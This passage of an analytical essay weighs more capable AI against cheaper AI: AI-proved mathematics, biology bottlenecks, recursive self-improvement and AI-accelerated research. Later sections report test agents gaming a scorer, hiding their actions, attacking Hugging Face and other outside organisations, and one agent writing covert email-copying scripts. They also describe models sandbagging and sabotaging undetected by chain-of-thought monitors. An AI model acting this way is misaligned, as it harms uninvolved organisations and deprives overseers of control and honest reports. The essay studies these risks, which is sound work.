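Mathematicians broadly accept the proof because its Lean version passed a computer check. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, said the problem had "apparently been settled". But it is in no hurry to finish its review, and its rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. In November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed a stronger result, one that involves no outside force. Nobody could fully check it at the time, the Hindustan Times reported, because the two had not yet released a file of numerical data.

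On 6 October, OpenAI followed its Navier–Stokes proof with 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to the International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. That suggests a success rate of about 9 per cent, though OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

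OpenAI withdrew three of these manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI revised another 14, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

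The most famous result came from Alpöge, who announced on 20 November that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis concerns how much the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Alpöge worked on the proof for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and published it as 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code states the hypothesis correctly and that the proof is valid, having checked it with several independent programs.

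Few people had expected this so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong records had put the chance of AI solving another prize problem by the end of the year at 10 per cent. So predictions about what the next model won't be able to prove deserve little confidence.

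### What the proofs were worth

The value of these results depends on what would have happened without a more capable model. Mathematicians already thought Navier–Stokes would be the next prize problem to be solved, and Buckmaster and Alpöge were getting close with the help of AI tools, including OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI's stronger model may have brought the answer forward by only a few months. Buckmaster also suspects that OpenAI drew on his and Alpöge's approach, which the company denies.

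It is similarly unclear whether proving the Riemann hypothesis required more capable AI. Understanding AI reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft of a rival proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. They are still checking it. If it is correct, we would soon have had a proof without AI. Alpöge's announcement also didn't say which version of Claude he used, so we can't tell whether his proof needed a model more capable than those already on sale.

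Many of the less famous problems in OpenAI's collection might otherwise have gone decades without a proof. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so cost is probably not why earlier models failed to find these proofs. Only the strongest model solved any problems on FrontierMath Erdős. These results are good evidence that more capability expands what AI can do in mathematics.

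Mathematical proofs are weaker evidence of practical benefit. The Riemann hypothesis has no immediate applications, according to the International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. A proof does confirm many results that mathematicians had derived by assuming the hypothesis. They had also hoped the proof would bring new ideas they could use elsewhere, but so far they have struggled to extract any.

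Buckmaster thinks that deeper insight into the Navier–Stokes equations could eventually lead to better models of turbulence and of lift in aircraft. That benefit depends on someone understanding the Navier–Stokes proof, and its 166 pages are very hard to read. "So far it's been very difficult to really extract any human understanding," the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told NPR. Alpöge has admitted that he doesn't fully understand his Riemann proof either, according to the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

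Jones's model can describe this outcome if Z is defined carefully. If Z is the number of proved theorems, AI has removed most of the bottlenecks and progress has accelerated enormously. But if Z is what mathematicians understand, the bottleneck is now reading, simplifying and explaining the proofs, which people still have to do. A future model might be much better at explaining its work, and that could be worth more than the ability to prove another theorem. An existing model might also help make the proofs readable at low cost.

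### Biology: waiting for experiments

Amodei thinks powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. These discoveries are often new ways to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He believes that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could happen at least ten times as often.

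He bases this partly on how past discoveries happened. The same few people often make several discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many successful projects also began with little money.

This evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Successful scientists attract better colleagues and equipment, so their later discoveries don't depend on talent alone. We also remember the overlooked ideas that eventually worked but not the ones that failed when tested. If an AI proposed a thousand promising connections, biologists would still have to find out which ones were real.

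In Jones's model, if half of the machine tasks don't improve and θ is −1, even infinitely productive AI would have to take over about 78 per cent of human research tasks to produce Amodei's tenfold speed-up. Amodei assumes something like that. He imagines AI designing experiments, controlling laboratory robots and telling people what to do, much as a senior scientist directs students. The next AI model will probably fall well short of this.

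The model also leaves out the time that experiments take. It assumes that doubling a laboratory's budget doubles its progress, but more money doesn't make a mouse age faster. Amodei says that growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and experiments on people years or even decades.

If a drug takes two years to design and eight to test, an AI that designed it instantly would cut the total from ten years to eight, so each drug would arrive only 1.25 times as fast. Choosing better drugs to test could help more. If the AI doubled the share of drugs that passed their trials, the same number of trials would produce twice as many treatments, even if each still took eight years to test.

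Amodei thinks trials could become much shorter too. Many are slow because the drug barely works, so researchers need many patients to detect its effect. A drug with a large effect needs a smaller trial, and regulators can approve it more quickly. He points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and suggests that about a year per drug is possible.

The COVID vaccines could be tested quickly because infections were common, so researchers soon saw whether vaccinated people were catching the disease less often. A treatment meant to prevent Alzheimer's or slow ageing might need many years to show a benefit, even if it worked well. Amodei hopes that scientists will find early signs in the body that reliably predict such benefits. Until they do, more capable AI can increase the number of good treatments in trials faster than it can shorten the trials.

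Recent results in biology are harder to interpret than those in mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times. If that account is right, most of the credit may belong to the group's earlier work. We can't tell from this case how much a more capable model would add.

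Biologists also have no equivalent of Lean, which can certify a mathematical proof that nobody understands. No computer can certify that a drug is safe. The Hindustan Times points out that in medicine and materials science, an unexplained answer still needs testing in the physical world. A model's success in mathematics may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly it could produce a cure.

### What specialised systems can do

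Laboratories can sometimes make discoveries with specialized AI systems rather than a more capable general model. AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize, and GNoME searches for new materials. Each can be far better than a person at its task without needing general skills such as writing or programming.

Amodei and Jones draw different lessons from AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. AlphaFold did much better than the careful physical models of proteins that scientists had spent decades building, so Amodei expects more general AI to solve other problems in biology. Jones sees it as evidence of bottlenecks, because a huge improvement in predicting protein shapes has not by itself sped up drug design very much.

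To design a cancer drug, researchers have to identify a harmful mutation, work out how the protein behaves in a living cell, and find a compound that disrupts it without serious side effects. Then they test the compound on cells, animals and people. AlphaFold helps with one of these steps. Specialised systems could help with several others, but someone has to build each system and collect the data for it.

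Specialized AI systems work best when scientists can state the question precisely and already have many correct answers for the system to learn from. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had measured over decades, but nobody has a comparable collection of known causes of Alzheimer's disease. A more capable general model could help with problems like this, where researchers have to decide what to measure, notice that a result looks wrong, or connect findings from different fields.

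Scientists can also combine specialised systems with cheap general AI. Language models can already write the code that runs a protein predictor and sorts its results. If this combination would have found a drug a year later than a more capable model did, the benefit of the more capable model is one year of earlier treatment, which could still be worth a great deal for a common and deadly disease.

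## Could capability research speed itself up?

AI can help with research on AI itself. If each new model makes AI researchers much more productive, the next one will arrive sooner, and the diminishing returns of recent years will be a poor guide to the cost of future progress.

Suppose the first step in capability takes a year, and each later step needs twice as much research as the one before. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as productive, the second step takes 16 months and the third about 21. If each model triples productivity, the second step takes eight months, the third takes just over five, and any number of steps would fit into three years. In reality, something would stop this acceleration, but the outcome depends heavily on whether research gets more productive faster than it gets harder.

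A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with a fixed supply of chips and human researchers. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that it might not, because even fully automated research can slow down if new ideas become harder to find.

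If such an explosion is possible, the next model's benefits and harms include those of all the later models that it brings forward.

### Why cheap AI and capable AI need each other

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides AI research into many tasks. It defines capability as the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as how much work AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already do. This definition of capability is narrower than usual, because if AI can already write code, writing better code counts as a gain in efficiency.

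In earlier models of AI research, enough weak researchers could replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. For the same reason, he doubts that enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one.

In his model, people have to do whatever tasks AI can't. Even if AI labour were free and unlimited, research capacity could not exceed this ceiling:

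*ceiling = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))*

L is the number of human researchers and α is the share of tasks AI can do. σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. With that value, the ceiling is about 5.9 times the capacity of the human researchers alone if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 366 times if it can do 90 per cent.

The table also shows research capacity with smaller amounts of AI labour, calculated from his equations as a multiple of what the human researchers could do alone.

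| AI labour, compared with the human researchers | AI can do half of the tasks | AI can do 90% of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times as much | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 times as much | 5.5 | 68 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 |

If AI labour only equals the human workforce, raising the share of tasks AI can do from half to 90 per cent adds nothing, because the same computing power is spread over more tasks. Increasing AI labour from 100 times the human workforce to an unlimited amount adds very little if AI can do only half of the tasks, because people still have to do the rest.

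Nobody has measured σ for AI research, and the ceiling depends heavily on it. If AI could do half of the tasks, the ceiling would be 2 at the bottom of Tadepalli's range for σ and about 59 at the top. If researchers duplicated each other's work, progress would also speed up by less than research capacity grew.

### Are both improving fast enough?

For an explosion to sustain itself, capability and efficiency must both improve fast enough to outrun the growing difficulty of research. Tadepalli measures this with two rates of return:

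*efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R*

*capability returns = k·s·g_h / [(1 − σ)·g_R]*

Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles for the same increase in effort. An explosion requires both to be above 1.

In the first formula, g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency and g_R is that of research staff. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. This gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. His efficiency estimate gives half its weight to the falling price of running open-weight models, after he removes the effect of cheaper hardware.

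In the second formula, g_h is the growth rate of METR's time horizon and s, which he puts at 46 per cent, is the share of that growth due to better software. The parameter k describes how research work is spread between short and long tasks. His value of 1.31 implies that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. He estimates capability returns at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

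Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them, only the capability condition in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in the remaining 7 per cent. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose.

The capability estimate rests on little data, though its margin looks comfortable. Tadepalli estimated k from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. When he included tasks longer than one hour, k fell to 0.52, which would lower capability returns to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike the job of deciding what to research. Tadepalli also assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer.

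Estimates of efficiency growth disagree much more. The price data alone would give efficiency returns of about 1.4, but the lowest of Tadepalli's four estimates would give about 0.1. That estimate comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which found that nearly all of the efficiency gains it studied between 2012 and 2023 depended on the scale of training. The gains that didn't depend on scale improved efficiency only 2.6-fold over the whole period. If that is right, better algorithms might achieve little without larger training runs. Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together.

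His model also leaves out shortages of computing power for training new models and for running experiments, which are two of the most likely obstacles. It includes only the computing power used to run AI researchers. Other omissions could make an explosion look less likely than it is. In the model, people always keep some of the tasks, and an AI with better research judgement than any human is treated only as more efficient.

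### Why making AI cheaper is not neutral

If companies stopped extending what AI can do and only made it cheaper, AI research would speed up for a while and then level off near the ceiling. A 5.9-fold increase in research capacity would be large, but it could not sustain explosive growth.

However, an explosion also depends on research that makes AI cheaper, and the returns to that research are more likely to be too low. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. On his central estimates, cutting efficiency returns by about 6 per cent would prevent an explosion, while capability returns would have to fall by about 71 per cent.

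A pause in capability research could also make the next advance in capability much more abrupt if efficiency research continued. If efficiency rose 2.5-fold a year, the same chips would supply about 100 times as much AI labour after five years. Suppose AI labour equalled the human workforce at the start of the pause. Extending AI from half of the tasks to 90 per cent would then add nothing to research capacity. Five years later, the same extension would raise research capacity from 5.5 to 68 times that of the human researchers alone.

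### What AI companies have measured

Of the published measures, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the closest to Tadepalli's idea of capability. The company listed 378 types of task involved in developing its models, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. In September 2026 it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Tadepalli could not use the index because Anthropic did not publish the task list or the individual ratings. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

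OpenAI said in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose the company's research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

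These measures show how much work AI does, but not how much that work speeds up research. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in August that it did not believe its models had doubled its pace of progress. In September, Anthropic again reported no sustained doubling.

Newer evidence, however, suggests that AI is speeding up capability research. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's best guess was that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from using AI. Taken literally, that means AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

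The acceleration is clearest in unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier Anthropic estimate, which left out the newest internal models, was 1.7 times.

This is the best evidence so far that AI is substantially speeding up AI research, but outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by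 how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

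On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day, it said in a share filing that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

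Staff report much higher numbers in surveys. In October, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. In its May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR had also criticised the company for counting a missing answer as a negative one in an earlier survey.

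Even accurate surveys would not show how fast the whole company was moving, because faster staff still wait for experiments and decisions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI progress would double if AI made staff work about five times as fast. Anthropic had suggested that doubling progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it was then observing. Neither guess has much data behind it.

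### Is the feedback strong enough?

Research progress can sustain its own acceleration only if each gain in capability makes the next one come faster, without more chips or staff. A doubled pace doesn't show that this is happening, because AI might speed up research once and then leave it at the new pace, or research might slow again as the easier improvements run out.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong this feedback would have to be. Their condition is:

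*(return to research) × (extra research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1*

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. One unit of algorithmic progress, a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, adds about 6.5 points to the ECI, so each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent (1 ÷ 6.5).

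The actual figure seemed to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff reported working about four times as fast with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think that is probably an overestimate, but they expect the feedback to be getting stronger.

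Their conclusion is fragile because the return to research is so uncertain. In one estimate they cite, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. That would lower the threshold to about 7 or 8 per cent a point, and the same survey would then suggest that the feedback was already strong enough. But research inputs may recently have grown much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

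The newer Anthropic survey doesn't settle the matter either, because the answers are too unreliable. An increase from 6-fold to 12-fold productivity would exceed the 15 per cent threshold if the models had gained fewer than about five ECI points in between. At 28 points a year, twice the recent pace at the frontier, that gain would take about two months. The surveys were a few months apart, so the feedback may have fallen somewhat short of the threshold.

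Forecasters have also been surprised. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Mowshowitz, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies these questions, had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026. Cotra argues that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year, but one year of faster progress isn't enough to show that the acceleration will compound. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

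### Could experiments set the pace?

AI researchers can produce ideas far faster than a company can test them. OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for work other than final training runs, much of it experiments. Without more chips, thousands more AI researchers would have to share the same machines.

How much this matters depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones, which nobody has properly tested. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, estimated how easily AI companies can substitute research labour for computing. Tadepalli reports that they found the two were good substitutes when they counted all research computing, but that more labour could not make up at all for a lack of computing when they counted only experiments at the scale of frontier models.

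AI could also run out of the kinds of improvement it is good at. If it can improve only some parts of the training process, the other parts become the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues expect this imbalance to cause temporary spurts of progress. They also point out that some improvements have a natural limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

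People may also remain a constraint. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. But AI seems to be getting better at the judgement people supply. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025.

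METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. However, its view changed several times during the assessment, and Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion. METR did not test what would happen with a fixed supply of chips. It ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Anthropic's computing power was still growing throughout.

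### Could the wider economy set the pace?

If better algorithms aren't enough, AI companies will have to buy more chips and data. Selling more capable AI can pay for these, but building data centres and persuading customers to change how they work takes much longer than improving a program. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. If AI adds little to economic growth, spending on AI research can't keep growing faster than the economy indefinitely.

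AI may also need real-world experience to learn. A company can generate millions of programming exercises and check the answers automatically, but it can't do the same for running a hospital or managing a construction project. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which help it do other valuable work. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

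A narrow acceleration would be worth much less than a broad one. It might bring many mathematical proofs and better programs sooner, while drug trials took almost as long as before. But a narrow acceleration may become a broad one. If an AI good only at improving algorithms discovered how to make models learn from far fewer examples, later models could learn to do medical or construction work from the little data that exists.

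## Which dangers come from more capability, and which from cheapness?

Capability creates a new danger when a model can do harm that no earlier model could, such as breaking into a bank's computers after every older model has failed. Cheapness spreads a danger that already exists. If a model could already break into the bank last year, the danger grows when ten thousand more criminals can suddenly afford to use it. Halting frontier research would stop new capabilities from creating new dangers, but existing dangers would keep spreading as prices fell.

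More capability brings two main risks. Skilled attackers could use a stronger model against targets they can't successfully attack today, and people could lose control of the model. A United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*.

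### When developers call a model dangerous

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI won't release it until the risk of severe harm has been sufficiently reduced. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

OpenAI treats a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many important, well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at this level. It had first treated a model as High only seven months earlier.

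Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into attacks. It might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI tested it again on 20 newer ones. Astra did far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found two flaws that the software's makers hadn't known about.

Anthropic has similar thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. Its models have reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but fell short of CB-2.

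These thresholds concern what a model can do if nothing stops it, so the actual risk also depends on the safeguards. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and it trained the model to refuse harmful requests. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time, a large improvement on Sol's 59 per cent. An attacker who made ten independent attempts at Astra would still have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also monitors accounts for abuse, which should make repeated attempts harder.

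### What AI agents did in 2026

The best-documented loss of control took place at OpenAI in July, while the company was testing the cyber skills of about 1,200 agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment, but the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to AND Magazine's *Part 2*, a commentary on the year's incidents.

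The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the attack exposed a limited amount of private data, though OpenAI said it did not affect customer data or the running of the service. Most of the activity came from an internal research prototype, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part in some of it.

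Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) says that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test, and that they then worked for days on getting the scorer to accept it.

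The agents were pursuing a high score, and the investigators found no sign of a wider plan against people. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed, agents disguised what they were doing, but they did so to deceive the scorer. This is only partly reassuring. The agents attacked Hugging Face because doing so seemed useful, even though the company had nothing to do with the test.

Anthropic had this problem too. In July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had misconfigured (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That number alone doesn't show how many were serious.

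On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects that safety training introduced this fault. The training was meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

Other recent claims need more caution. Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành*, a Vietnamese news report, says that Arizona's attorney general has opened a criminal inquiry into OpenAI and other companies over signs that AI agents had broken into banks' networks. An inquiry doesn't establish that they did. IBTimes UK reports that investigators found that ordinary technical faults caused the computer failures that hit US aviation, banking and Microsoft in November, which some people had blamed on AI.

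### Poor containment or dangerous capability?

Much of what went wrong looks fixable. OpenAI says the safeguards it already used on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic could have configured its tests correctly. Training may also be a cause. METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs rewarded such behaviour, and whether the planned fixes address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

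OpenAI found that Astra behaved better than Sol, a less capable model, so more capability does not always mean worse behaviour. OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks in a simulated version of the July test, where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. The company reports in *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks.

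The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Because the test counted completed attacks, Astra's higher figure could reflect greater skill, a greater tendency to attack, or both.

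The two results can both be right, because the risk depends on more than how often a model misbehaves:

*expected harm = (chance of an unauthorised attempt) × (chance that it succeeds) × (damage if it succeeds)*

Suppose an older model attempts an unauthorised attack in one of every 1,000 jobs and succeeds in 5 per cent of its attempts. A newer model attempts half as many but succeeds in 40 per cent. The newer model completes 20 attacks in every 100,000 jobs, compared with five for the older one. Better training can offset greater capability, but only if it cuts the attempt rate by at least as large a factor as the success rate rises.

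Good behaviour in one model doesn't always carry over to the next. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its task, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The tests were useful because they caught the fault before the public could use the model. By November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

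People close to the events expect the damage from such failures to grow. One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast assumes that future agents will be more capable and just as badly behaved, but continued progress implies only that they will be more capable.

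The July attack is therefore evidence of poor containment and training, but it is also evidence that such mistakes do more harm when models are more capable. Agents too weak to break into Hugging Face would at worst have spoiled OpenAI's test. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the attack and Astra's cyber skills had underscored the growing risks of more capable systems.

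### Why models are getting harder to monitor

Developers partly rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. If that reasoning includes a plan to get around a restriction, a monitoring program can stop the model. This works only while the reasoning reveals what the model is doing.

OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well it could monitor Astra in this way, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text.

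Most of these findings come from tests in which people instructed Astra to evade the monitors, so they don't show that it evades them in normal use. But they weaken the evidence that Astra is well behaved. A model that can underperform undetected could hide a dangerous ability during the tests used to decide whether its developer may release it.

Some of the decline may come from Astra's use of a looped transformer, a design that sends information through the same parts of the model several times, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing anything down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety researchers who worried less about Astra than about competitors adopting and extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects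 of AI, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

Developers could agree to avoid such designs, though they would probably lose some efficiency. The part of the problem that comes from capability itself would be harder to avoid. Astra already needs no written reasoning for many tasks that earlier models could not solve without it, and a model that doesn't need to write out its plan gives a monitor less to read.

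### How dangerous capabilities spread

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why a dangerous capability doesn't stay with the company that first develops it. Better chips and algorithms have two effects. The access effect is that training a model to a given level gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders usually reach new capabilities first.

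The table shows both effects for a dangerous capability that costs $1 billion to train today. It uses the rates from the earlier discussion of scaling, with chips improving 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold.

| Years from now | Cost of training to the dangerous level | Training that $1 billion buys, at today's prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $255 million | $3.9 billion |
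| 2 | $65 million | $15 billion |
| 3 | $17 million | $60 billion |
| 5 | $1.1 million | $926 billion |

After five years a small company could afford to train the dangerous model, while a leader with an unchanged budget could train something far more powerful. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that governments should watch the largest developers most closely, since new dangers will usually appear there first. The time before others catch up is the best chance to prepare. They note some exceptions, such as specialised biological models, which can be dangerous without needing much computing power.

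Open-weight models make the spread much faster, because users don't have to train anything. The developer can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, and users can often remove its safeguards.

AISI reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models it tested in mid-2026 matched the cybersecurity performance of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

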